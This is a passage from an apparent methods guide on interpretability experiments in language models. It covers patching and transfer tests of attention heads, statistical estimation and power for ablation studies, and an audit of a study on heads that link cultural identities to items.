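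Wessel used a more convincing design from Yang and colleagues to find the heads. In this design, a successful patch produces an answer that *neither* prompt would give. Suppose the donor prompt's examples follow ABA and the prompt ends with "lamp river", so the right answer is "lamp". The recipient prompt's examples follow ABB and the prompt ends with "river lamp", so the right answer is also "lamp". If a head carries the ABA rule, patching it should push the recipient towards "river". In Gemma, patching one symbolic induction head raised the score of the new answer relative to the old one by an average of 1.40 with one example in the prompts and 9.02 with ten.

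Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used the same idea in a longer task. Each prompt had a table that assigned letters to languages, followed by a passage, and asked for the letter of the passage's language. Suppose the donor's passage is in Japanese and the recipient's is in Finnish. If the patch carries the donor's language, the model should answer with the letter for Japanese in the *recipient's* table. Patching the residual stream over the last twelve tokens at layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B made the model give this letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters on average.

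In a smaller run, the predicted letter was by chance also the donor's own answer in 8 of 60 pairs. Excluding those pairs barely changed how often the model chose the predicted letter after a patch at layer 39 (from 43.3% to 44.2%), but at layer 57 the rate fell from 36.7% to 28.8%. Some of the apparent transfer at layer 57 was therefore probably the model copying the donor's answer. Mazaheri also treats low accuracy on the recipient's original question as a warning of copying. This check seems less useful, because a patch that fully installed the donor's language would also lower that accuracy.

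Single heads had much smaller effects on the answer. On 80 pairs, patching the whole stream at layer 39 newly produced the predicted letter in 29, patching the layer's attention output did so in one, and patching its most prominent head did so in none. The two smaller patches still raised the predicted letter's lead over the other wrong letters by 0.35 to 0.44, compared with 2.56 for the stream. Counting changed answers would not have shown this effect, which is another reason to measure log-odds.

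All three patches moved an internal readout of the language by amounts within 12% of one another. A patch can therefore change such a readout far more than it changes the model's answer.

### Reassigning the donors

Even when every donor is of the right kind, the result can depend on which donor is paired with which recipient. Mazaheri tested this on a second task, in which the model tracked objects as they changed places. The test covered 42 components, including layer outputs, attention blocks and single heads. Mazaheri patched each component using 140 donor-recipient pairs, corrected for the number of tests, and repeated the procedure with the pairs reassigned. The four sets of pairs gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 components were significant in all four sets.

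Of the 12 components that were significant in some sets but not others, ten were individual heads in layer 39 with tiny effects. A researcher who used only one set could have reported effects for several heads that would not have replicated with another set. Larger effects, such as those of the residual stream and whole attention blocks, were much more stable across sets.

In the radio experiment, the researcher could take baker-sourdough donors from several versions of the square that use different scenarios and names, and reassign them a few times. Each donor has to stay in its row of the donor table. If a baker-rosin prompt sometimes replaces a baker-sourdough prompt, the results will mix heads that carry a match signal with heads that carry an identity.

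### Heads that pass every test except transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, asked whether heads that pass the usual tests also carry a computation that works in another prompt. The study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on five families of questions (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd and even, dates, and clock times), giving 15 combinations of model and family.

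Quirke first looked for heads that met three conditions. Setting the head to zero had to hurt performance on one family of questions more than on the others, a simple classifier had to be able to read the type of computation from the head's output, and restoring the head's normal output on the prompt tokens had to repair at least 70% of the damage. The classifier test was weak evidence, because random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as the selected heads.

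In the transfer test, the donor might ask which of four numbers is the largest and the recipient which is the smallest, with the same four numbers in both. A head that carries "choose the largest" should push the recipient towards the largest number. Quirke's plan compared this patch with four controls:

- A *same-computation* donor also asks for the smallest number, but with different surface details. If it moves the answer as much, the head carries general context.
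- A *same-answer* donor has the recipient's answer but reaches it by another computation, as when 9 is a sum in one prompt and a product in the other. If it moves the scores as much, the effect is not specific to the computation.
- A *same-prompt* donor is the recipient itself, which checks the patching code.
- A *matched-random* patch has the same size as the real one but random content, which measures mere disturbance. Quirke's table of transfer results gives no figures for this control.

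These are the results for the six single heads that repaired the damage:

| Model and family | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the donor's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number properties | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison (layer 8) | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison (layer 6) | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
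| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 | Same-computation donor did more (+1.338) |
| Mistral, comparison | 95% | +0.126 | Same-computation donor moved the answer's lead at least as much |

The Qwen result shows why the controls are necessary. The increase of 1.209 means that the donor's answer became more than three times as likely, but a donor that required the same computation as the recipient had a slightly larger effect. The patch was therefore probably carrying general information about the donor prompt.

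Two groups of five heads failed as well. In Mistral's comparison task, patching the group lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%, but patching from a donor with the same answer lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%.

Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if it changes which answer ranks first. This is a strict test for the Llama number-properties head, because removing that head completely lowers the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.118. But the strictness of the test doesn't explain most of the results, since the score of the donor's answer barely rose or even fell in four of the six heads.

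Quirke says the full set of transfer tests covers roughly 8 of the 15 combinations, and the published tables have transfer results for only six. One of those six is Qwen's arithmetic, where the main head acts almost entirely while the model produces its answer. Restoring that head on the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, so it was not a suitable candidate for carrying a computation from one prompt to another. The eight failures therefore come from the other five combinations.

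Quirke's claims also became more cautious between versions of the paper. An earlier version proposed a preliminary taxonomy of heads that keep the processing of the prompt on course, heads that make particular answers more likely and heads that carry a weak trace of the computation. The current version uses these categories only to describe particular heads in particular models. It still concludes that necessity, readability and repair are not enough to show a portable computation, but adds that the failed transfers do not prove such a computation absent.

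### What a failed transfer shows

Quirke's positive controls support that caution. One added a function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task, to the residual stream. In prompts that left the kind of comparison open, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. A signal known to carry a task can therefore fail to override a direct instruction. The recipients in the transfer tests all contained such an instruction, so a head that did carry "choose the largest" might well have failed too.

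An explicit instruction can be overcome in at least some models. Quirke trained a small model three times on addition and subtraction. In one of the three runs, adding a vector for the other operation raised the rate of switching from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random vector of the same size. The models from the other two runs had not formed a compact signal to move, so Quirke couldn't test the method on them. Wessel's prompts specified a rule clearly with ten examples, yet patching one head still moved the scores a long way towards another rule. However, Wessel chose heads by how far patching them moved the scores, while Quirke chose them by how much damage removing them caused.

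The recipient can also undo a patch. Mazaheri patched the donor's language into a 64-layer model at different layers and checked for it at layers 46 to 51. A patch at layer 33 left no detectable trace. At layer 36 about half of the effect survived, and from layer 39 nearly all of it did. The recipient's passage was still in the prompt, so later layers may have picked up the original language from it again. Mazaheri thinks this is the most likely explanation but didn't test it by hiding the passage after the patch. Later layers in the radio example could do the same, because the recipient still contains the words "violinist" and "rosin".

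A failed transfer therefore counts against the claim that the head's output has the same meaning in any prompt, but not against the weaker claim that the head helps to pair people with topics in the prompts where it normally works. The factorial ablation tests this weaker claim directly. A head whose output has meaning only in the prompt that produced it could pass the ablation test and fail every transfer, and both results would be correct.

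A failed transfer is more informative when the researcher knows how large an effect the test could have missed. Quirke also tried to switch Qwen between addition and subtraction inside longer sums, such as $(a + b) \times c$. The donor's operation determined the answer in none of 32 trials in either direction, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. A large effect is therefore unlikely for the signal that Quirke moved. But Quirke had no successful transfer at the same layer for comparison, so the layer may have been the wrong place to intervene.

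A useful companion test is to patch the whole residual stream at the same tokens, just after the head's layer. If the stream doesn't transfer either, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong place or a recipient that is hard to change, and has learned little about the head. If the stream transfers but the head doesn't, the information is present but the head's output alone isn't enough to move it. Patching many components together may not be enough either. Mazaheri patched all 14 attention and feedforward outputs from layers 36 to 42, which raised the predicted letter's lead by a statistically insignificant 2.5 percentage points, while patching the stream at layer 42 raised it by 42.5. Adding more heads to a failed patch therefore won't necessarily make it work, possibly because outputs computed in the donor don't fit with the rest of the recipient.

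## Estimating the effects and their uncertainty

An ablation experiment can produce thousands of scores, from which the researcher has to estimate the head's effect on the pairing of identities with items. The simplest way is to compute one number for each square and average them. The spread of those numbers shows how far off the average might be.

### The difference of differences

For one square in one context, $D$, the part of the pairing effect that disappears with the head, takes four steps to calculate:

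1. With the head intact, score all four cells, averaging each one over the answer orders.
2. Subtract the average mismatch score from the average match score to get $P_{\text{intact}}$.
3. Ablate the head, score the same prompts again and repeat the subtraction to get $P_{\text{ablated}}$.
4. Subtract $P_{\text{ablated}}$ from $P_{\text{intact}}$ to get $D$.

With $Y$ for the scores from the intact model and $Y'$ for the scores after the ablation, the whole calculation is

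$$D = \frac{(Y_{11} + Y_{22} - Y_{12} - Y_{21}) - (Y'_{11} + Y'_{22} - Y'_{12} - Y'_{21})}{2}$$

$D$ is a three-way interaction because changing the identity, the item or the head's state reverses a score's sign in this formula.

To add context as a factor, the researcher computes $D$ separately for the decision and the direct question, then subtracts the second from the first. This is a four-way interaction, built from 16 scores. Ablating the head that helped the model retrieve the association reduced the pairing effect from 1.4 to 0.4 in the decision and from 4.0 to 1.2 in the direct question, so $D$ is 1.0 and 2.8, and the four-way interaction is −1.8. Subtracting the $D$ of control heads works in the same way, with the choice of heads as the extra factor.

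Here are invented results for head B in six squares. No person or topic appears in more than one of them.

| Named people | Pairing effect, intact | Pairing effect, head B ablated | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist, baker | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Beekeeper, potter | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Tailor, plumber | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Jeweller, vet | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Falconer, printer | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Sommelier, roofer | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
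| Average | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The six values of $D$ have a standard deviation of 0.53. Dividing this by the square root of the number of squares gives a standard error of 0.53/√6 ≈ 0.21, the typical distance between an average of six values and the true average. With six squares, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average, from 0.25 to 1.35 (p ≈ 0.014). Head B seems to help, but the results are compatible with anything from about a sixth of the pairing effect to more than four-fifths of it.

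Subtracting within each square before calculating the spread is important because squares with a large pairing effect tend to keep a larger one after the ablation, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. Treating the two middle columns as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.32.

### Log-odds, percentages and probabilities

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces the probability from 0.73 to 0.50 if the log-odds start at 1, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 if they start at 4.

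Suppose ablating a head cuts the pairing effect from 1.4 to 0.4 in a decision and from 4.0 to 3.0 in a direct question. The loss in log-odds is 1.0 in both contexts, so there is no interaction with context on that scale. But as a share of the original effect, the loss is 71% in the decision and 25% in the direct question.

Both descriptions are right. The equal losses in log-odds support the claim that the head contributes the same amount to the scores in both tasks. The percentages support the claim that the decision depends more on this head than the direct question does, because the model also answers the direct question from other sources that survive the ablation. Neither measure shows how often the model's answers change, which requires probabilities or the answers themselves.

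Real results can differ just as much between scales. When Floro and Benedetto cut attention edges in Mistral-7B, the pairing effect fell by 0.81 in decisions and about 3.3 in direct questions, but these drops were similar shares of the original effects (23.5% and 26.6%). Researchers comparing contexts should choose the scale in advance and report the original effects so that readers can convert the results between scales.

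Percentages also become unstable when the intact effect is small. If ablation changes a pairing effect from 0.1 to −0.3, the square has lost 400% of its effect, and a few such squares could dominate an average of percentages. Dividing the average loss by the average intact effect is safer, and gives 0.8/1.6 = 50% for head B.

An interaction can change sign between scales. In the earlier example of a ceiling, an equal loss of 1 in log-odds widened the gap in probability between a match score of 6 and a mismatch score of 0. If the match score had lost 1.5 while the mismatch score still lost 1, the gap would have shrunk in log-odds, from 6.0 to 5.5, but grown by about 22 percentage points in probability. Uri Simonsohn (2017) discussed this problem on the statistics blog Data Colada and traced the point to an earlier, highly cited economics paper.

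Sometimes an ablation changes the pairing effect in the same direction on every scale. In the original violinist-baker square, ablating head B lowers both match scores and raises both mismatch scores, so the pairing effect weakens on any scale that rises with log-odds. For example, it falls from 28 to 8 percentage points if we count only the named person and "either". Ablating head C lowers all four scores equally, which leaves the pairing effect unchanged in log-odds but raises it from 28 to 31 percentage points. A change that appears on one scale but not another is poor evidence that a head takes part in the pairing.

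### Why prompts about one item are not independent

Since the scores don't vary from run to run, the uncertainty in $D$ comes from the choice of prompts: would the average have been similar with other people and topics? (If the researcher cares only about the seven days of the week and tests all seven, this question does not arise.)

Prompts about the same topic help less with that question than prompts about different topics. Suppose that each of the six squares gives the same $D$ in all six answer orders. Treating the resulting 36 values as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.21 to 0.08, even though the 30 additional values contain no information about any other topic.

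In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that experiments on language sample words as well as people, so a result might come from peculiarities of the words. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains the general principle with a test of cat food. A month of feeding produces 56 measurements, but if they come from only seven cats, the maker learns much less about cats in general than it would from 56 different cats.

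Tests that ignore variation among people or among stimuli can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that allowed for variation among people or among words but not both. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found substantial biases of the same kind in that field, including in well-known data sets. They recommend treating both people and stimuli as samples from larger populations in the same analysis.

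An experiment on one language model resembles a psychology experiment with a single participant. Its results can generalize to new items for that model if the analysis treats items as a sample, but not to other models, however many prompts the experiment uses.

### Counting the effective number of prompts

The *design effect* measures how much information the researcher loses when prompts share items. If each item has $m$ prompts and the results for two prompts on the same item have a correlation of $\rho$, then

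$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Floro and Benedetto have 847 match-mismatch pairs on 66 items, or about 12.8 pairs per item. Their paper doesn't report the correlation, so suppose that it is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 11.8 × 0.3 = 4.55, and the 847 pairs are worth about 186 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.1. The answer depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

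| Correlation within an item | Design effect | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 847 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 388 |
| 0.3 | 4.55 | 186 |
| 0.6 | 8.10 | 105 |
| 1 | 12.83 | 66 |

The formula also assumes that every item has the same number of pairs. If a few items have most of the pairs, the effective number is lower.

Writing more prompts about the same items soon helps very little. With 66 items and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number cannot exceed 66/0.3 = 220. Ten times as many pairs would raise it only from 186 to 216. Westfall, Kenny and Judd, in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, describe the same kind of ceiling in psychology. An experiment with too few stimuli may have a low chance of detecting a real effect, even with an unlimited number of participants.

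### Item averages and crossed random effects

The simplest remedy is to average the results for each item and run the test on the averages, as Floro and Benedetto do. The researcher then has 66 numbers instead of 847 and doesn't need to know the correlation. Using one $D$ per square serves the same purpose in the radio experiment.

Item averages deal with only one kind of overlap. If "the violinist" appears in prompts about ten topics, any peculiarity of that phrase affects ten of the averages. The researcher can avoid this by using each identity in only one square, as in the table for head B. When identities have to recur, a model with *crossed random effects* can account for both kinds of overlap:

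$$D_{ij} = \delta + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average effect of the ablation on pairing, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are how far the effects for item $i$ and identity $j$ depart from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The model estimates how much the $u$ and $v$ terms vary and widens the uncertainty around $\delta$ to account for that variation.

Suppose that items account for 30% of the variance in 847 results, identities for 20% and everything else for 50%. If the results are spread evenly over 66 items and 77 identities, the squared standard error, as a fraction of the total variance, is

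$$\frac{0.3}{66} + \frac{0.2}{77} + \frac{0.5}{847} = 0.0077$$

This equals the squared standard error from about 129 independent results. Allowing for items alone would have given 186.

A researcher who fits such a model to the raw scores, instead of first computing $D$, can easily leave out the most important term, the *random slope*, which allows the effect of a condition to vary from item to item. A *random intercept* only allows some items to have higher scores than others in every condition. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items, in which the condition had no effect on average. When every item appeared in both conditions, likelihood-ratio tests gave a significant result in 44% to 50% of experiments for models with only random intercepts, and in about 6% for models with all the slopes that the design allowed. The intended rate was 5%.

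A study of interactions needs a random slope for the interaction itself. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated a three-factor design that resembles a common question about heads. For example, half the squares might be about occupations and half about festivals, and the researcher might ask whether a head matters more to the pairing of occupations. Each square has only one topic, but it includes both matches and mismatches, each with the head intact and ablated. The model therefore needs a random slope that lets the ablation's effect on the pairing vary from square to square.

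These are the false-positive rates for the three-way interaction in Barr's simulations, which had 24 units (the equivalent of squares). The target was 5%.

| Observations per cell | Intercepts only | All slopes except the necessary one | Necessary slope only | All slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 12.4% | 15.9% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 19.7% | 24.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

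Statistical models with every slope except the necessary one did worse than those with no slopes. With either kind, taking more observations in each cell made the problem worse, because the estimates appeared more precise even though no new squares had been sampled. This is a danger with language models, because running another hundred paraphrases takes almost no compute.

Statisticians disagree about how many slopes to include. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that including every possible slope can make real effects harder to detect. In simulations with 24 items, Barr and colleagues found that the full model detected a real effect 61% of the time and the intercepts-only model 94%. But after they corrected for false positives, the full model did slightly better, at 59% to 53%. For most tests of heads, the researcher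 can avoid the dispute by computing one $D$ per square and running a t-test on those values. The spread of $D$ between squares already includes the variation that the necessary slope would capture.

### Choosing heads on some items and testing on others

The chance error that helps a head get shortlisted can be large enough to look like a real effect. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects the pairing, and that the researcher estimates each head's $D$ with a standard error of 0.21. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, or 0.56. Without a correction for selecting the largest of 144 estimates, its p-value would be about 0.01.

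New prompts are a fair test of the shortlist only if they are about new items, so the researcher has to split the squares by item. If prompts about rosin appear in both the selection set and the test set, a head that reacts to a quirk of the word "rosin" will do well in both. Recurring identities should also stay on one side of the split where the design allows it. The researcher also has to fix the ablation method, the scale and the controls before looking at the test results, since trying several and keeping the best is another form of selection.

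Splitting the squares into one half for choosing heads and another for testing them leaves fewer for each step. When squares are scarce, the researcher can swap the halves, repeat both steps, and average the two test results. If the two halves lead to different heads, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any particular head.

Repeated searches for a circuit on the same task can disagree substantially. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between such circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On the Anna-and-Tom task, the average overlap was 0.89 in GPT-2 small and 0.88 in Llama 3.2 1B. On a task about one number being greater than another, it was 0.64 in the same Llama model. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 78% of their parts.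 The standard deviation of the circuits' error rates in this case was only about 4% of the average. Circuits with noticeably different parts can therefore perform about equally well, so a good test result doesn't show that only the selected heads could have passed.

### Many heads and many models

If 144 heads have no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level will produce about seven false positives. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/144 = 0.00035, and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Choosing five heads on squares outside the test set leaves only five tests to correct for, which raises the threshold to 0.01.

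The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the share of positive findings that are false, on average. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The first $k$ results then count as findings. Suppose five heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four heads pass, compared with one under Bonferroni.

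The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is looser than Bonferroni, suits a shortlist that the researcher will test again, because one false lead among several good ones does little harm. Bonferroni is more suitable for a claim about a particular head. A study that tests the same hypothesis in several models also needs to correct for the number of models, as Floro and Benedetto do with Benjamini-Hochberg.

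When p-values come from random control heads, a stricter threshold requires more draws. Huang's 1,000 draws could not produce a p-value small enough to meet the Bonferroni threshold for 144 tests, which requires at least 2,879 draws.

### Comparing two results

Researchers often want to claim that a head matters in one condition and not in another. Finding a significant effect on decisions and a non-significant one on direct questions doesn't show that the head is specific to decisions.

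Andrew Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, compares two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant (p = 0.012), while the smaller one equals its standard error and is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

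P-values that look far apart can be compatible with equal effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would find convincing. The two results are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

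To claim that a head matters more for decisions, the researcher has to test the four-way interaction directly. Suppose $D$ is 0.5 for the decision and 0.2 for the direct question, each with a standard error of 0.2. Treating these as independent gives a difference of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.28. But both estimates come from the same squares. If a square with a large $D$ in one context usually has a large one in the other, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is

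$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.13$$

The difference is now significant (p ≈ 0.02). Readers can't work this out from two averages and their standard errors, so a study should publish the results for each square.

The same reasoning applies to controls. If the control heads have a $D$ of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, their confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. This result is not significant, but the controls' effect could still be as large as that of many heads under test. To claim that a control has no important effect, the researcher should decide in advance what size of effect would matter and show that the interval excludes effects that large.

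### How many squares a test needs

Interactions usually need larger samples than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows how large the difference can be. With balanced data, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times the sample size.

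Other sources give smaller multipliers. *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 for one a quarter of the size. Most of the disagreement is about units. The pairing effect is half the plain difference of differences (1.4 instead of 2.8 in the original radio square), and its standard error is also halved. Gelman's interaction is half the size of the main effect when measured as a plain difference of differences, so it is a quarter of the size of the main effect when measured as a pairing effect. Both calculations then give 16.

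A condition that weakens an effect is also harder to detect than one that removes it. Simonsohn, again on Data Colada, considers a study of 100 people split evenly into two groups, and a follow-up that tests whether another condition changes the effect. If that condition removes 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs four times as many people in each group. It has four groups, so it needs 800 people in total.

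Tests on language models have the advantage that every prompt can be used in every condition. A researcher can run the same square with the head intact, with the head ablated and with each control ablated, but can't observe a person both with and without a drug at the same time. For head B, the standard deviation was 0.72 for the intact pairing effects and 0.53 for the losses, so the three-way interaction was easier to estimate than the two-way one.

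For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of $\Delta$ at the 5% level, the researcher needs roughly

$$n = 7.84\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 + 2$$

squares, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effect between squares. Some invented but plausible values show how quickly the requirement grows:

| Question | $\Delta$ | $s$ | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ablating the head weaken the pairing? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7 |
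| Does it do so more than ablating a control head? | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27 |
| Does it do so more in decisions than in direct questions? | 0.2 | 0.8 | 128 |

The hard part of running 128 squares is finding 256 identities, each with an item that belongs to it and not to its partner. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since comparing the intact model with one ablation takes 15,360 runs at 60 prompts per square. A researcher who can find only 40 identities can still answer the first question in the table, but would need an effect of about 0.5 to answer the last one.

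A pilot study can provide a value for $s$, but its estimate of $\Delta$ is often too large. *Interaction analyses* warns that small samples tend to overestimate effects, especially when researchers follow up only the pilots that looked promising. Setting $\Delta$ to the smallest effect that would matter to the conclusion is safer, though this usually means writing more squares.

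## A full example: heads that link cultural identities to items

Floro and Benedetto had to make most of these choices in one experiment, so their study is a good one to audit from start to finish. Their main claim is that two or three attention heads in each model help link a cultural item, such as Feng Shui, to the identity it belongs with. They also claim that models acquire this mechanism before they are trained to follow instructions, and that models have learned many more of these links than they use in decisions. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well but is weaker for the other two.

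### The questions in N4

The prompts come from N4, one of eight sets that Wang, Phan and colleagues built in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) to test whether a model can tell when to treat social groups differently. They had reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership.

In half of N4's 2,000 questions, the correct answer treats two people differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize. N4's correct answer is the Caucasian American, not the Lakota tribal member. If the item is a tiara instead, the correct answer is that both should feel free to wear it.

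Wang and colleagues collected the items by hand from websites, including Wikipedia and Britannica. They tried to include only clear cases, in which an outsider would gain something material, such as a prize or a fee, from another group's culture. N4's premise, which they present as a value judgement, is that such exploitation is harmful. Floro and Benedetto add that the scenarios mostly reflect an American view of who owns what.

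Wang and colleagues count only 67 scenarios in the 2,000 questions (Floro and Benedetto count 66 items), so each half contains about 15 wordings of each scenario.

### From N4 to 847 pairs

For each cultural item, Floro and Benedetto wrote match prompts that offer a choice between a related identity, R, and an unrelated one, U. In the mismatch prompt, a second unrelated identity, R′, replaces R. For example, a match prompt about the Holi festival might offer an Indian person and a Cambodian person, and its mismatch prompt would replace only the Indian person. This gave 847 pairs of prompts.

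Anything the model associates with Holi alone cancels within a pair, because both prompts mention Holi. But the model may be more likely to name an Indian person than the substitute whatever the topic, so Floro and Benedetto's claim that any change in the answer is due to the pairing of identity and item doesn't hold for a single pair. Such preferences cancel only through the rotation across the whole set.

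Even then, they cancel exactly only in an average over pairs, and the significance tests use averages over items. The two averages differ when some items have more pairs than others. Holi has five pairs, while the average item has nearly 13. Suppose the model prefers identity X to identity Y by 1.0. One item has ten pairs with X as the match and Y as the substitute, and two other items have five pairs each with the roles reversed. The preference cancels over the 20 pairs, but the mean of the three item averages is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. This probably matters little for the knockout results, because a preference that is the same before and after the knockout doesn't affect the change.

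Some of the mismatches may also be faulty, because Floro and Benedetto's rule for keeping related groups out of them relies on labels. If Holi's only label is "Indian", a Hindu person could count as unrelated to a Hindu festival.

Questions about who should *avoid* something raise a different problem. If neither candidate for the war bonnet is Lakota, both should avoid it, and none of the three answers fits. Floro and Benedetto don't say whether they reworded or removed these questions.

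### The score

The outcome is the log-odds of the equal-treatment answer, (c), over the two people combined:

$$S = \ln \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

A high S means that the model leans towards treating both people alike. This is the reverse of the radio example, where a high score meant naming someone. S doesn't depend on *which* person the model prefers, so Floro and Benedetto measured that separately.

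They tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, each in two versions. The base version has learned only to predict text, and the instruct version has had further training to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the average score was 2.98 on match prompts and 6.43 on mismatch prompts:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}} = 2.98 - 6.43 = -3.45$$

The pairing effect is therefore 3.45. "Either" is about 20 times as likely as naming someone at the average match score and about 620 times as likely at the average mismatch score. Adding the related identity thus multiplies the odds of naming someone by about 31.

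The pairing effect was smaller in the other instruct models, at 1.95 in Gemma, 0.98 in Llama and 0.91 in Nemo. Llama and Nemo also didn't default to equal treatment. Their average scores were below zero even on mismatch prompts, so they leaned towards naming someone when neither person had a tie to the item.

The base models barely distinguished the three answers. A model that gives each letter the same probability scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, and every base model's average was between −0.85 and −0.52. Their pairing effects ranged from 0.044 to 0.192. All eight effects were significant in tests on the 66 item averages.

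### Choosing the heads

To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto measured how strongly each head attends from an identity back to the item. They summed the attention over the item's tokens and averaged it over the identity's tokens, so that long names would not count for more. For each head, they calculated this value for the identity in position (a), the identity in position (b), and the average of the two.

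They then trained a classifier to tell match prompts from mismatch prompts using these numbers. Mistral has 1,024 heads and so 3,072 numbers per prompt, but there are only 1,694 prompts. An ordinary regression with more inputs than examples can fit the data perfectly by chance. Floro and Benedetto used a sparse (L1-regularised) logistic regression, which minimises

$$-\sum_n \ln p_n + \lambda \sum_m |w_m|$$

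Here $p_n$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label for prompt $n$, $w_m$ is the weight on input $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Floro and Benedetto fitted the classifier five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the items, and kept the heads selected in at least three of the five fits.

This left three heads in Mistral, three in Gemma, two in Llama and two in Nemo, all between layers 7 and 16. The numbers are small partly because of the method. If ten heads have similar attention patterns, a sparse regression can keep one and drop the other nine, so the result doesn't show that only two or three heads in each model link identities to items. Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that the search also misses any head that spreads its attention widely but writes something important.

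They ran the search on the instruct models and reused the same heads in the base versions. The main result, two or three heads in each of eight models, therefore comes from four searches.

### Cutting the edge from identity to item

The item always appears before the answer options, so the identity's tokens can attend back to the item but not the other way round. Floro and Benedetto cut the edge from R to the item in the selected heads and measured the pairing effect again:

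| Model | Heads (layer.head) | Instruct, before and after | Change | Base, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.16, 9.23, 12.9 | 3.45 → 2.64 | −23.5% | 0.0438 → 0.0399 | −9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.14, 13.13, 16.15 | 1.95 → 1.69 | −13.2% | 0.1915 → 0.1651 | −13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7, 8.17 | 0.98 → 0.82 | −16.4% | 0.0491 → 0.0420 | −14.5% |
| Nemo 12B | 8.9, 10.24 | 0.91 → 0.80 | −12.3% | 0.1026 → 0.0848 | −17.4% |

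In Mistral Instruct, the knockout reduced the pairing effect by 0.81, from 3.45 to 2.64. The related identity now multiplied the odds of naming someone by about 14 instead of 31. The effect varied by item. For the five Holi pairs, it fell from 6.00 to 3.95, or by 34%.

The controls are good by the standards of this field. Cutting the edge from U to the item strengthened the pairing effect by 5% to 6% in every instruct model. Floro and Benedetto also made the R cut in 100 random sets of heads per instruct model, drawn from the same layers. The average change was within 0.2% of zero in every model, with a standard deviation of at most 1.0%. None of the 400 sets had an effect close to that of the selected heads.

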